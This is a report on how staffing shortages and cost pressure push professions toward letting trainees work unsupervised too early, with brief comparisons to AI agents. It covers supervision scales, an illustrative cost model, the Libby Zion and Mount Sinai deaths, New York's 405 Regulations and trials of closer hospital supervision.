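# Staffing and commercial pressure toward premature entrustment, in the professions and with AI agents

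## What entrustment is and how shortage and cost act on it

In medicine, aviation and other work where mistakes can kill, newcomers start under supervision and earn the right to work alone. Entrustment is the decision to let a person do a task with less supervision than before. People now make the same decision about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or changing files. Normally the candidate must meet a requirement, called a gate, before entrustment. Entrustment is premature when it comes before anyone has found the person or agent ready by the standard that was supposed to apply. Premature entrustment does not always end badly, because many people who start too early cope.

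Supervision takes the time of experienced people, who are usually scarce and well paid. An employer short of staff or money therefore has a constant reason to skip or loosen the checks required before supervision is reduced.

### From watching to acting alone

Medical educators have described the steps most precisely, largely through the work of Olle ten Cate, an education researcher at University Medical Center Utrecht. As ten Cate (2022), in *How can Entrustable Professional Activities serve the quality of health care provision*, sets them out, there are five levels of supervision:

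1. The trainee may be present and watch.
2. The trainee may act under direct supervision, with the supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee may act under indirect supervision, with the supervisor elsewhere but quickly available.
4. The trainee may act unsupervised, with at most general clinical or managerial oversight.
5. The trainee may supervise others.

The levels attach to pieces of work and not to people. A doctor may be at level 4 for running a routine clinic and at level 2 for a lumbar puncture in a child. A medical licence suggests level 4 across the board, but ten Cate points out that newly licensed doctors in practice work at level 3 or even level 2 for most activities. (An AI agent that must send a permission prompt, a request for a person's approval, before each action sits at roughly level 2.)

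Some programmes divide supervision into finer steps. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) used a scale for American trainee paediatricians with three steps between a supervisor in the room and no supervisor. First the supervisor double-checks all findings, then only the key findings, then reviews findings from a distance, for example by phone. Each step frees some of the supervisor's time, so a busy department gains at each one by moving a trainee along early.

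Entrustment requires more than skill. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate names four conditions for trust: ability, integrity, reliability and humility. Entrustment also gives the trainee a right to act, and the supervisor who grants that right accepts some risk to patients.

Supervisors grant that right in two ways. Many times a day, a supervisor decides on the spot to leave the room or to accept a trainee's report without a further check, and that decision applies only to the case at hand. A formal decision also covers future cases, and ten Cate compares it to a "mini-license" for one activity. He wants teams to base formal decisions on many observations, because a single supervisor's impression depends on the setting, the supervisor's readiness to trust and their relationship with the trainee. Staffing most easily affects the on-the-spot decisions. *Applying occupational and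 organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes them as often implicit and often guided by clinical service needs, so a student may see a patient alone because the ward is busy.

### Two kinds of gate

A judgment-based gate opens when a competent assessor decides the candidate is ready. In a hospital training programme, the clinical competency committee, which reviews a trainee's record and assigns a supervision level, can make this decision. A count-based gate opens at a fixed number, such as the 1,500 flight hours that American rules generally require of a new airline co-pilot.

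A count is easy to verify and hard to distort. However, it measures exposure, so a quick learner and a slow one pass on the same day. A judgment can directly address whether the candidate is ready, but it depends on assessors who may be rushed, friendly with the candidate or short of staff themselves. An employer under pressure to entrust people sooner can normally get round a count only by persuading whoever owns the rule to relax it or by breaking it, and both leave a trace. The same pressure can lower an assessor's standard a little each year without anyone recording the change.

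### When supervision pays for society but not for the employer

A simple model, made up for this report along with its numbers, illustrates where the employer's interest diverges from the public's. Supervising one act costs *s*. Without supervision, the act goes dangerously wrong with probability *p* and causes a loss *L*. The supervisor stops a share *c* of those errors, called the catch rate. The employer bears a share *f* of any loss, and patients, insurers and the public bear the rest.

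Supervision then prevents an expected loss of c·p·L per act, of which f·c·p·L would have fallen on the employer. An employer that counts only its own costs drops supervision when

s > f·c·p·L

although society loses by the change whenever

s < c·p·L.

If s = $40, p = 0.01, c = 0.5, L = $20,000 and f = 0.3, the expected loss from an unsupervised act is $200. Supervision halves that loss, but only $30 of the $100 saved goes to the employer. The employer pays $40 for supervision, so it stops supervising. It then gains $10 per act while everyone else loses $70, a net loss of $60.

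The same formula gives the error rate at which each party would stop supervising the trainee. For society, supervision stops being worth its cost once p falls to s/(c·L), here 0.4%. The employer's threshold is always 1/f times as high, at s/(f·c·L), or about 1.3%. The employer would therefore stop supervising a trainee who goes dangerously wrong once in a hundred acts, even though supervision would still be worth its cost to society.

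Changing one or two numbers at a time shows what shortage, liability and inattention do:

| Case | Cost of supervising | Loss prevented | Employer's part of it | Employer's net gain from supervising | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $40 | $100 | $30 | −$10 | $60 |
| Supervisors plentiful (s = $20) | $20 | $100 | $30 | $10 | $80 |
| More liability (f = 0.5) | $40 | $100 | $50 | $10 | $60 |
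| Inattentive supervisor (c = 0.2) | $40 | $40 | $12 | −$28 | $0 |
| One supervisor spread over four trainees (s = $10, c = 0.2) | $10 | $40 | $12 | $2 | $30 |

A shortage raises *s*, because each hour a scarce supervisor spends watching a trainee is an hour taken from their own work. The change from the second row of the table to the first shows an employer that supervised willingly but stops when supervisors become scarce, though neither the trainee nor the danger has changed. Liability raises *f*, which makes the employer more willing to supervise. Inattention lowers *c*, and a supervisor who catches little is hard to defend in a budget meeting, even if overwork is the reason. In the last row, which is probably the most realistic, a wider span of supervision (more people, cases or agents per supervisor) leaves the employer slightly better off than either close supervision or none, while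 society gets half the benefit that close supervision would have given it.

In this model, a shortage can also justify less supervision. If *s* rose above $100, for example because the supervisor was the only surgeon for many miles, society too would do better to let the trainee work alone. Entrustment could then be the right decision even if it was premature by the official standard. The model's most obvious omissions are the skill that trainees gain from being watched and corrected and the skill they gain from managing alone.

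One study has estimated *f* for hospitals. *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues, 2007) calculated the cost of 465 injuries caused by medical care in Utah and Colorado hospitals in 1992, and compared it with what the hospitals themselves paid in malpractice insurance premiums and extra care they could not bill for. Hospitals bore 22% of the total. For injuries due to negligence, their share was about 30%, according to the Commonwealth Fund's 2008 summary of the same title, which is the source of the 0.3 in the example above. The share varied widely, and one hospital passed on none of its injury costs while another passed on 97%.

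These figures are old and come from only two states. An average share is also not quite the right input for the model, because an employer should respond to the cost of one more injury. Mello and colleagues note that malpractice insurers hardly adjust premiums to a policyholder's record, so the effective *f* could be well below 0.3. It could also be higher, because their count leaves out bad publicity, which does affect hospitals. They also cite a narrower study in which hospitals absorbed about two-thirds of the cost of extra inpatient care for five kinds of injury to Medicare patients.

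American negligence law uses a similar comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge left without its attendant, Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. This is society's side of the model, with supervision as the precaution. If every victim of a missing precaution sued and recovered in full, the employer's share would be 1 and the two thresholds would coincide. But Mello and colleagues estimate that 2 to 3% of negligently injured patients file a claim, and only about half of those recover anything.

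### Drift without a decision

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how organisations can reach the same result as the employer in the model without anyone calculating it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes people at work as always having some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation fails economically, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Management pushes away from the first boundary by asking for efficiency, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes lead toward the third. Day-to-day variations in how people work act as small experiments, which Rasmussen likens to the random jostling of molecules in a gas, and under steady pressure the way people work shifts toward the edge of safe practice.

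Extra layers of protection do not stop this and may hide it. When several defences overlap, dropping one has no immediate visible effect because the others still hold, so each person who drops one sees a shortcut that worked. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People dealing separately with design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship had each economised within their own job, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

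Supervision is especially prone to this kind of erosion. At the error rate in the example, a supervisor who stops checking will see nothing go wrong in ninety-nine acts out of a hundred, and a nurse or pharmacist may catch the error in the hundredth. The supervisor then concludes from experience that the checks were unnecessary.

Rasmussen supports the argument with court reports on disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Organisations that faced the same pressure but stayed well away from the safety boundary do not appear in such reports, so the evidence makes the mechanism credible without showing how often the pressure pushes organisations over the boundary. By the same mechanism, wider safety margins tend to get used up, and safety campaigns work only for as long as someone keeps pushing. Rasmussen puts more hope in making the boundary explicit and visible to the people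 who work near it.

A gate is one way to make a boundary explicit. But Rasmussen also observes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter (civil servants can strike simply by doing so), and a gate can give way in several ways:

- The body that owns the rule changes it, so that candidates who would have failed now pass.
- An official grants a waiver, which is permission to proceed although the candidate has not met the gate.
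- The rule stays in force and nobody enforces it.
- The candidate meets the requirement on paper only, with signatures in place of assessment.
- The employer gives the task to a cheaper grade of worker to whom the gate does not apply.
- The employer widens the span of supervision, so that a supervisor remains in name while the catch rate falls.

The first of these is the hardest to assess, because once the rule has changed, everyone who passes is ready by the current standard. The dispute is then about whether the authority had evidence about readiness or only needed the staff. Loosening a rule does not prove that the authority gave in to pressure, since the old rule may have been too strict.

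### Judgments that held nobody back

Sometimes assessors judge trainees honestly, but the result doesn't determine whether they graduate. American paediatric training is a well-measured example. *Graduating Residents' Readiness for Unsupervised Practice* (Schumacher, Michelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the supervision levels that competency committees gave residents (doctors in specialist training) who were graduating in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The committees rated them on 17 core activities of general paediatrics. Of the 1,322 residents rated on every activity, the committees judged 414, or 31.3%, ready to do all 17 unsupervised. The other 908 were graduating too, so for most of these doctors completing the programme mattered more than the committees' judgment.

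The figure does not mean that two-thirds of new paediatricians are unsafe, because readiness for all 17 activities is a demanding test. No activity had more than 89% of residents ready. Even if every activity had reached 89%, only about 14% of residents would have been ready for all 17, assuming that readiness for one was unrelated to readiness for another. The activities also differ in urgency. In the 2020 study, Schumacher and colleagues found 98% of graduates ready to care for a healthy newborn, 63% ready for practice management and 53% ready to treat common behavioural and mental health problems. They suggest that a new doctor could reasonably learn practice management after graduating. It is harder to dismiss the finding that only 77% were ready to resuscitate and stabilise a patient.

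The ratings themselves are open to doubt. Between the first and last year of the 2025 study, the share of residents rated ready for everything rose from 18.0% to 38.5%. Residents are unlikely to have improved that much in two years, so the rise probably came at least partly from committees changing how they used the scale. Schumacher and colleagues allow for reasons other than actual readiness. The 31.3% figure also measures ratings, not patient injuries, and it doesn't show whether shortage or cost had anything to do with the decision to let the residents proceed. It shows only that a profession can rate people "not yet ready" and still let them proceed.

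The same thing happens at a later stage of training. *Pediatric Fellows and Their Ability to Meet Minimum Supervision Levels at Graduation* (2025) followed 1,480 fellows, doctors training in a paediatric subspecialty. Programme directors had earlier identified minimum levels for clinical activities. At graduation, 117 fellows fell short on at least one activity, and some still needed direct supervision. Eighty-three of the 117 (70.9%) obtained board certification anyway, compared with 80.6% of the fellows who had met every minimum.

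*Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (van Loon, Teunissen and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 12 supervisors in Dutch obstetrics, which had used formal entrustment for about a decade. The supervisors used the entrustment records chiefly for feedback. Informal trust was key to deciding who could work alone, partly because a supervisor can withdraw it the next day. Some residents worked alone without formal entrustment, and others had it but lacked their supervisors' confidence. Twelve interviews in one specialty cannot show how common either case is, but they suggest that a formal entrustment process may exist without controlling who works alone.

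American boards are now trying to connect the two. The American Board of Medical Specialties, the umbrella body for the certifying boards, reported in September 2026 (ABMS (2026)) that the paediatrics and surgery boards plan to use such judgments in initial certification decisions by 2028. Family medicine has gone further. Its residents are already eligible only if the programme director attests that they are competent in a set of core outcomes, 14 since June 2026 and all 15 from 2027. Paediatrics has cut its list from 17 activities to 12, and programmes will begin reporting on these to the board in 2028, according to APPD's *Newly Revised 12 General Pediatrics Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs) Now Available* (2025), a notice from the association of programme directors. Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and here the measuring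 channel is the ratings, which the change will put under strain. A committee that withholds a rating in 2028 may hold back a doctor whom a hospital is waiting to hire, which was hardly a worry while the ratings decided so little.

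## Resident doctors at night in New York hospitals

American teaching hospitals have three main ranks of doctor. The attending physician is fully trained and has final responsibility for the patient. Residents have finished medical school and are training in a specialty, which takes three years in general internal medicine and longer in surgery. An intern is a first-year resident.

In the 1980s, junior doctors largely ran New York's hospitals at night. Benjamin Chu, who sat on the state commission that later investigated, told Peradotto (*A Most Vexing Issue*, 2006) that residents there were "notoriously" unsupervised, and that a doctor two or three years out of medical school could be the most senior person in the building.

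Using residents to cover nights was cheap for hospitals. A resident's salary does not rise with the hours worked, so one more night on the ward costs the hospital almost nothing, while an attending who stays overnight expects extra pay or a free morning. When the state proposed shorter hours for residents in 1987, the head of the hospitals' association predicted "tens and tens of millions" in extra operating costs, Lees reported in *N.Y. Would Limit Work Hours, Mandate Patient Monitoring*. The head of the residents' union complained that residents were "cheap labor" who filled in for missing support staff. The two disagreed about the rules, but both assumed that residents saved hospitals money. About a decade later, six New York hospitals dropped out of a scheme to reduce their resident numbers. Hospital officials said that replacing residents with less qualified workers "does not make financial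 or operational sense", California Healthline reported in *GME*.

In the previous section's model, the cost of supervising one act, *s*, is high at night because an attending who stays in the building may have only a few decisions to check.

Doctors also defended the arrangement as good training. A prominent internist told the commission that a third- or fourth-year resident was often better placed than a senior attending to help an intern in trouble, because attendings' technical skills fade with disuse. Bell (2003), the commission's chairman, recounts this with disapproval in *Reconsideration of the New York State Laws Rationalizing the Supervision*. The internist's argument is reasonable for placing a difficult line but weaker for diagnosis. Relying on the telephone was also a problem, because an attending at home could correct only the decisions that someone phoned about, and residents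 of the time took pride in not calling a senior doctor at night (ACEP News, 2013).

### Libby Zion

Libby Zion, an 18-year-old college student, arrived at New York Hospital at 11:40 p.m. on 4 March 1984 with a high fever and bouts of thrashing that came and went. She died at 7:30 the next morning. The fullest account of the night comes from Farber (1988), in *Who Killed Libby Zion?*, who worked from thousands of pages of testimony at the doctors' disciplinary hearings. It places the doctors as follows:

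| Doctor | Rank | Where during the night |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond Sherman | Attending | At home, on the telephone |
| Martin Carr | Chief resident | On duty in the hospital; discussed the intern's other patients with her before Zion arrived |
| Maurice Leonard | Junior resident | Emergency room |
| Gregg Stone | Junior resident | With Zion until about 3 a.m., then in his apartment across the street with a pager |
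| Luise Weinstein | Intern, nine months into the job | Covering about forty patients, with Zion two floors above most of them |

Leonard telephoned Sherman twice, and they agreed to admit Zion. Stone examined her, suspected a viral illness, and discussed it with Sherman for about twenty minutes around 2 a.m. Stone also suggested a small dose of Demerol, a painkiller, to stop her shaking. Weinstein ordered it, and Zion received it at 3:37. She had been taking an antidepressant, Nardil, and the standard drug reference warned of deaths when patients took the two together. After 4 a.m. a nurse called Weinstein twice about Zion's agitation. Weinstein ordered a restraint and then a sedative by telephone, and stayed on her own floor. At 6:30 an aide found Zion's temperature was 108°F. Sherman had told Zion's father that he would come if the doctors needed him, and neither Leonard nor Stone asked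 him to. The father recalled telephoning shortly after midnight and asking Sherman to come, but Sherman did not remember the request. No attending physician examined her at the hospital before she died.

The cause of death is still in dispute. Zion's father and the state blamed the combination of Demerol and Nardil, but the defence's medical experts testified that the dose was at most half the usual one and that a reaction would have come within minutes, not hours. Early tests suggested traces of cocaine, which later tests did not confirm. The medical examiner recorded an inflammation of the lungs but thought it highly unlikely that pneumonia alone had killed her. According to Ryan's *Zion v. New York Hospital*, a civil jury decided in 1995 that the Demerol was a proximate cause. It found Sherman, Stone and Weinstein negligent, but also found that the hospital's system of supervising young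 doctors did not depart from accepted practice. *Reckless or negligent?*, by the hospital's lawyers Bensel and Goldberg, reports that the jury found the hospital negligent in giving Weinstein so much work, but did not find that this had caused the death.

It is unclear whether an attending at the bedside would have saved her. Several of the defence's experts, including heads of medical departments, said that in 1984 they had not known about the drug interaction either. An attending on the ward might have made more difference after 4 a.m., when the nurses wanted a doctor to come and the one responsible for her had forty patients.

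Weinstein was working under indirect supervision, level 3 on ten Cate's scale, but the responsible attending did not see the patient that night. Nobody had skipped a required check on her readiness, because the standards of the time did not include one. Weinstein got Zion because she was next in line for a new admission, and she was covering forty patients because the area had only one intern on the night rota.

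### The grand jury and the 405 Regulations

A Manhattan grand jury examined the case in 1986 and indicted nobody. Its report traced the most serious deficiencies to inexperienced doctors working in emergency rooms and to interns and junior residents practising without supervision. The jurors wrote that, as a result, the least experienced doctors might be caring for the sickest patients. They asked the state to require attending physicians to supervise interns and junior residents "contemporaneously and in person".

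The jurors also wrote that the current practice of long hours "may be cost-efficient for hospital budgets" at the expense of quality. The same reasoning applies to leaving attendings at home. Farber thought the report rested on incomplete information and contained important errors, and found no evidence that tiredness had affected Weinstein's judgment.

The state health commissioner then appointed nine physicians under Bertrand Bell, a professor of medicine in the Bronx. The Bell Commission reported in October 1987, and its recommendations became part of the state's hospital code in 1989 as the 405 Regulations. The regulations have separate rules for supervision and hours.

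The supervision rule requires a doctor of attending level in the hospital at all times. IPRO's *Hospital Compliance* (2024), the state inspector's guide, sets out a large exception. If a hospital can document that its patients' attendings are immediately available by telephone and can readily come in, a trainee may supervise routine care on site. The trainee qualifies by length of training, and must be in the final year or have completed at least three years. The terms are stricter for surgery, where the attending must personally supervise every procedure that needs an operating room or general anaesthesia and must see the patient at least daily afterwards.

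The rule limits residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and to 24 hours in a row, with one full day off each week. According to Bell, the 80 came from a calculation his friend Roger Platt made in the summer of 1986, while Bell was reviewing a draft of the rules. Five ten-hour days make 50 hours and leave 118 in the week. A resident on duty every fourth night would work about a quarter of those, roughly 30 more, for a total of 80. The limit was therefore based on a tolerable rota rather than on evidence about when tired doctors become dangerous.

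The new rules might have allowed the hours and supervision on the night that prompted them. Bensel and Goldberg point out that Stone and Weinstein could have worked the same hours under the new limits. New York Hospital had a chief resident on duty and an attending on the telephone, which could have been enough under the supervision exception, depending on how far the chief resident was through training and whether Zion's care counted as routine.

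### Nine years without inspectors

The state gave hospitals money to help them comply ($226 million, according to a 1989 press release that Bell cites) but did little to check whether they had. In March 1998 investigators made surprise visits to twelve teaching hospitals and found that none complied with the limits on hours. More than a third of the residents worked over 85 hours a week and a fifth worked 95 or more, according to Williams in *Doctors' Hours Alarm New York*. The state fined nobody that time. The investigators did not find any medical errors by the 291 overworked residents, though visits that rely on rotas and interviews are not a good way to look for errors.

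The president of New York and Presbyterian Hospital, formed from a merger that included the hospital where Zion died, called the rules "ridiculous, very arbitrary and very capricious", California Healthline's *NEW YORK* reported. Critics of the hospitals blamed the long hours on money, particularly cuts in what managed-care insurers paid, according to *Managed care blamed for overworked NY residents* (1998).

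Newspapers and television reported the survey prominently, and Bell credits that publicity with making hospitals take the law seriously. Enforcement funding followed in 2000, and the health department could now carry out yearly audits and unannounced visits and fine a hospital up to $50,000. Peradotto reports that two years later, 54 of the 82 hospitals the department surveyed (66%) were still out of compliance, compared with all twelve in 1998. The drop fits Bell's view that compliance was improving, but the two surveys are not strictly comparable because complaints had prompted the 1998 visits.

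The state contracted the inspections to IPRO, a non-profit that also reviews the quality of care for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. According to IPRO's 2012 guide, hospitals with more than ten trainees get an unannounced visit every three years and a written assessment in the years between. Nearly all of the guide's fifteen pages concern hours, and supervision comes at the end. To check hours, inspectors compare rotas, interviews and timed records. To check supervision, they ask residents whether they can reach a senior doctor, and they look in patients' charts for notes such as an attending's statement that they examined the patient and agreed with the resident. Such a note shows that an attending got involved at some point, but inspectors mostly depend on the resident to tell them who was in the building at 4 a.m. Chu, who later had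 to make New York's city hospitals comply, thought residents still felt pressure to keep quiet, because a department chief has so much power over a young doctor's career.

### What the national accreditor took up

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education accredits residency programmes across the country, and a programme that loses its accreditation is in serious trouble. In 2003 the council introduced national limits on hours, with the same 80-hour week. Bell welcomed the limits but complained that the council did "not even mention" supervision, the main concern of both the grand jury and his commission.

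Bell believed the council had acted to keep the government out. Bills to limit residents' hours had reached both houses of Congress in 2001, and *Resident perspectives on duty hour limits and attributes of their learning environment* also describes the council's limits as a response to them. He agreed with a *New York Times* editorial that the council's board represented hospitals, doctors and medical schools that benefited from residents' cheap labour. He also thought the profession did not want to discuss supervision, because it raises the awkward question of who is responsible for a patient whom only residents have seen.

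This is a critic's reading of the council's motives, and there is a simpler explanation that does not depend on them. The threat from Washington was about hours, and so was the petition that Public Citizen, a consumer group, sent to the federal workplace-safety agency in 2001. Bell himself had signed it. An agency that protects workers can limit a doctor's hours much more naturally than it can make the doctor's boss come in at night. If the council wanted to head off such demands, it only needed to limit hours.

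In 2008 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that every residency programme have supervisors on site around the clock (Farnan and Martin, 2018, *Clinical Supervision and the Learning Environment*). The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education did not require this. Its standards that took effect in 2011 defined types of supervision, one of which applies when the attending physician is at home and available by telephone while residents look after the hospital.

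The current wording is similar. Richmond University Medical Center's *Institutional Resident Supervision Policy* (2024) quotes it:

- **Direct supervision:** the supervisor is with the resident, or, where the specialty allows it, watches through telecommunication technology.
- **Indirect supervision:** the supervisor is not watching but is immediately available for guidance, and can provide direct supervision.
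- **Oversight:** the supervisor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback.

Unless the council's committee for a specialty is stricter, New York Medical College's *GME Policy on Supervision of Residents* lets residents work overnight without an attending on site if a named attending is reachable and able to come in. On paper, Sherman would have met those conditions. When Farnan and Martin taught the Zion case to other medical educators in 2018, they presented the same sequence of events under the heading "If it happened today".

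### Mount Sinai

The next death to make the front pages happened at Mount Sinai Hospital in Manhattan on the afternoon of Sunday, 13 January 2002. Weekend cover, like night cover, is thin, and that afternoon it was thinner than usual.

*State cites hospital's treatment of liver donor who died* (Ochs, 2002) and the press release reprinted with it describe the health department's findings on the death of Michael Hurewitz, a 57-year-old journalist. Hurewitz gave about 60% of his liver to his brother, and the operation went well. Three days later, on a Sunday, he began to vomit brown material, a sign of bleeding. For three hours, the only doctor on the unit was a first-year surgical resident with 34 patients. She had five months of surgical experience, including twelve days on that unit. She called the transplant fellow, a more senior trainee, who was at a bookstore outside the hospital. He advised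 against passing a tube into the stomach, came back, and prepared another patient for surgery without examining Hurewitz, who died that afternoon. The surgeon who had operated on Hurewitz never visited him afterwards, which violated state rules. The hospital's president disputed the finding that supervision was inadequate.

This time Mount Sinai had broken an existing rule. The 405 Regulations do not allow an intern to be the senior doctor on site, even if a more senior doctor is available by telephone. The state cited 18 deficiencies and fined the hospital $48,000, the most the law allowed. The hospital had already suspended liver transplants from living adult donors to other adults, and the state ordered the suspension to last at least six months. In August the state found 33 more violations, added $66,000 in fines and extended the suspension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Hospital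 Faces More Penalties*. The programme got permission to resume in March 2003 (News On 6, 2003).

Bell made this case the centrepiece of his argument the same year, and he told it somewhat larger than the records do. He had the intern caring for Hurewitz "along with 36 other patients", where the state counted 34 in all. He wrote that the state shut down "the service", but transplants from dead donors continued, as did those from living adults to children. (He slipped on the Zion case too. He wrote that the state had never cited her attending, whereas Farber describes the misconduct charges it brought against Sherman in 1987.)

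He writes that the closure cost Mount Sinai more than $70 million. The hospital had done 35 of the suspended operations in the previous year, so each would have had to bring in $2 million to account for the whole loss, which is hard to believe. Some of the loss may have come from patients who went elsewhere for other treatment. Mount Sinai did about 200 liver transplants of all kinds a year, according to CBS News' *The Sacrifice*. But the hospital was also in financial trouble for other reasons. It "had long been running in the red", with deficits of more than $100 million a year, according to The New York Sun's *Weaving Gold From Straw at Mount Sinai*. In 2005 it was heading for its first profit in five years, according to *Hospitals Facing Pressure* in the same newspaper, so the losses had probably begun before Hurewitz died.

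Bell's point holds even if the suspension cost only a tenth of what he said, because that is still about sixty times the $114,000 in fines from the first two rounds. In the earlier model, a fine of that size hardly changes *f*, the employer's share of the loss, while closing a profitable programme can raise it sharply.

### Medicare and the attending's bill

Medicare's payments encourage hospitals to use residents, but they also encourage attendings to be present. By Bell's figure, Medicare spent about $8 billion a year on training residents in the early 2000s, which helps make them cheap for hospitals. Since 1996, ACEP News explains, an attending who bills Medicare for a service in which a resident took part must have been present for its key components. LSU Law Center's *Supervising Medical Students and Residents* warns that an attending who bills without having been present risks civil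 or criminal prosecution for fraud.

The government had already begun to challenge such bills. The University of Pennsylvania's physicians agreed to pay about $30 million in 1995, and the federal health department's inspector general then audited other teaching hospitals under its Physicians at Teaching Hospitals programme. Auditors checked past bills against patients' charts for evidence that the attending had taken part. The hospitals protested that Medicare had not stated the standard clearly until 1996. The audits gave attendings a reason to write better notes, which took less effort than spending more time with patients.

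The Pennsylvania settlement alone was 600 times the $50,000 fine that New York could later impose for breaking the 405 Regulations. The payment rule can also be enforced without an inspector on the ward, because the attending has to leave a claim and a chart that auditors can compare years later. For operations and daytime procedures, where there is a definite service to bill for, payment probably did more than regulation to bring attendings into the room. ACEP News puts the 1996 rule first among four events that improved supervision, but this is a professional newspaper's judgment, and testing it would require comparing hospitals with more and fewer Medicare patients.

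The condition has much less force at night. An attending who stays home loses the fee for whatever the resident does at 3 a.m., but can examine the patient at 8 a.m. and bill for that. Sherman was planning to see Zion at about that hour. Zion was 18, so Medicare almost certainly did not cover her.

The limits on residents' hours, which Bell thought had missed the point, may have brought patients more of their attendings' time. Farnan and Martin present a study that asked hospital patients which doctor was most involved in their care. The share who named the attending was 20% before the national limits of 2003, 29% between 2003 and 2011, and 37% after the stricter rules of 2011. The share who named a resident or intern fell from 20% to 12%. Medicare's condition was in place throughout, so it does not easily explain why more patients named the attending. A plausible reason is that residents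 had fewer hours to give and attendings did some of the work themselves. Other things also changed in those years, including the spread of hospitalists, attendings who work only in hospitals. The figures don't show how much of the attendings' time was at night.

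## Trials of closer supervision in hospitals

The grand jury that examined Libby Zion's death and the Bell Commission both assumed that having an attending on the ward makes patients safer. In 2008 the Institute of Medicine stated this as a finding. *The Effect of Overnight In-House Attending Coverage on Perceptions of Care*, by Trowbridge, Almeder and colleagues, cites the Institute's conclusion that errors and deaths fall and care improves when senior doctors supervise trainees more closely.

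Few researchers had checked whether closer supervision helps patients. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* cites a 2001 count in which only 0.7% of articles in leading medical education journals used patient outcomes to measure performance. Since then, several hospitals have added senior doctors and measured the effects, and most found no significant improvement. The clearest sign of harm from thin supervision comes from operating theatres, where researchers compared patients by how many operations their anaesthetist oversaw at once.

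### Attendings on morning rounds

*Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) reports a trial of closer supervision on a general medical service at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Under the standard arrangement, residents did morning rounds of existing patients alone and discussed the patients with the attending later in the day, while under closer supervision the attending joined the rounds. Twenty-two attendings each worked both ways in random order, over 44 two-week blocks and 1,259 hospital stays. Because each attending served in both groups, differences between strict and relaxed attendings largely cancelled out.

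The trial's registry entry (reproduced in Syfrah, 2017) defines errors as preventable injuries plus near misses. Five research nurses searched patients' records, incident reports and pharmacy logs for errors. Four doctors classified what the nurses found, without knowing which kind of supervision each patient had received.

The error rate was 107.6 per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision (95% confidence interval 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 under closer supervision (76.9 to 104.0). The rate was 15% lower under closer supervision, but if supervision made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five (P = 0.21). A rough calculation from the P value suggests that the trial had an 80% chance of a significant result only if closer supervision cut errors by about 30%. It could easily have missed a reduction of 15 or 20%, which many hospitals would welcome.

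According to The Hospitalist, attendings discussed new patients at the bedside in both the standard and closer-supervision groups. The trial therefore tested an additional daily review, during the daytime, of patients whose diagnosis and treatment an attending had already gone over.

### Senior doctors on the night shift

Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, studied night-time care of much sicker patients. The trial ran for a year in the medical intensive care unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, where three residents covered every night. In about half the weeks, chosen at random, an intensivist (an attending who specialises in intensive care) worked with them from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the daytime intensivists went home and took calls.

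Of the patients who arrived when an intensivist was due to stay overnight, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others. There was also no significant difference in the main outcome, length of stay in the unit, or in readmissions or the share of patients who went home from hospital. For the main outcome, 1,408 patients would have given the trial an 86% chance of detecting a 20% change in the rate at which patients left the unit, and it included 1,598.

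Here too, the comparison group was well supervised. Residents were expected to discuss every new admission and critical event with an intensivist or a fellow within an hour, in person or by telephone. The intensivists at home typically took two calls a night.

Kerlin and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 49 American intensive care units that may explain their result. Having an intensivist at night was associated with lower mortality in the 22 units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients by day, but not in the 27 where they did, as they did in Pennsylvania. The comparison was observational, so the units may have differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that a night specialist helps most where patients otherwise see few specialists.

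Care can also change in ways that mortality rates don't show. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* examined 3,553 deaths among patients admitted to 27 units with strong daytime staffing. Among these patients, those in units with night intensivists died 2.5 days sooner after admission and less often at night. One possible reason is that a senior doctor was there at night to discuss with the family whether to continue treatment.

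On ordinary wards the evidence is weaker. Penn State Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania put an attending on its general medical service overnight from September 2012. Before that, a first-year resident had covered the teaching service's patients at night, more senior residents had admitted new ones, and the attendings had been available by telephone. The hospital compared 2,722 night admissions before the change with 3,762 after it:

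| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Average stay | 3.09 days | 3.08 days |
| Moved to intensive care on the first night | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Moved to intensive care at any time | 3.5% | 4.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new attending from that of other changes, such as the sepsis alert the hospital introduced during the study. The transfers to intensive care are also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that patients deteriorated more often or that someone noticed sooner.

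*Transition to an In-House Night Float System for Critical Care Fellows* (Chapman, Badami and colleagues, 2021) also reports that, in earlier studies of night cover in intensive care, patients got treatment sooner but their outcomes did not consistently improve. More recently, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reviewed programmes in which hospitalists work by remote link. One comparison with traditional locum hospitalists found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions. This is mildly encouraging for remote supervision, though the comparison tested how doctors cared for patients, not how they oversaw trainees.

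### Whether residents ask for help

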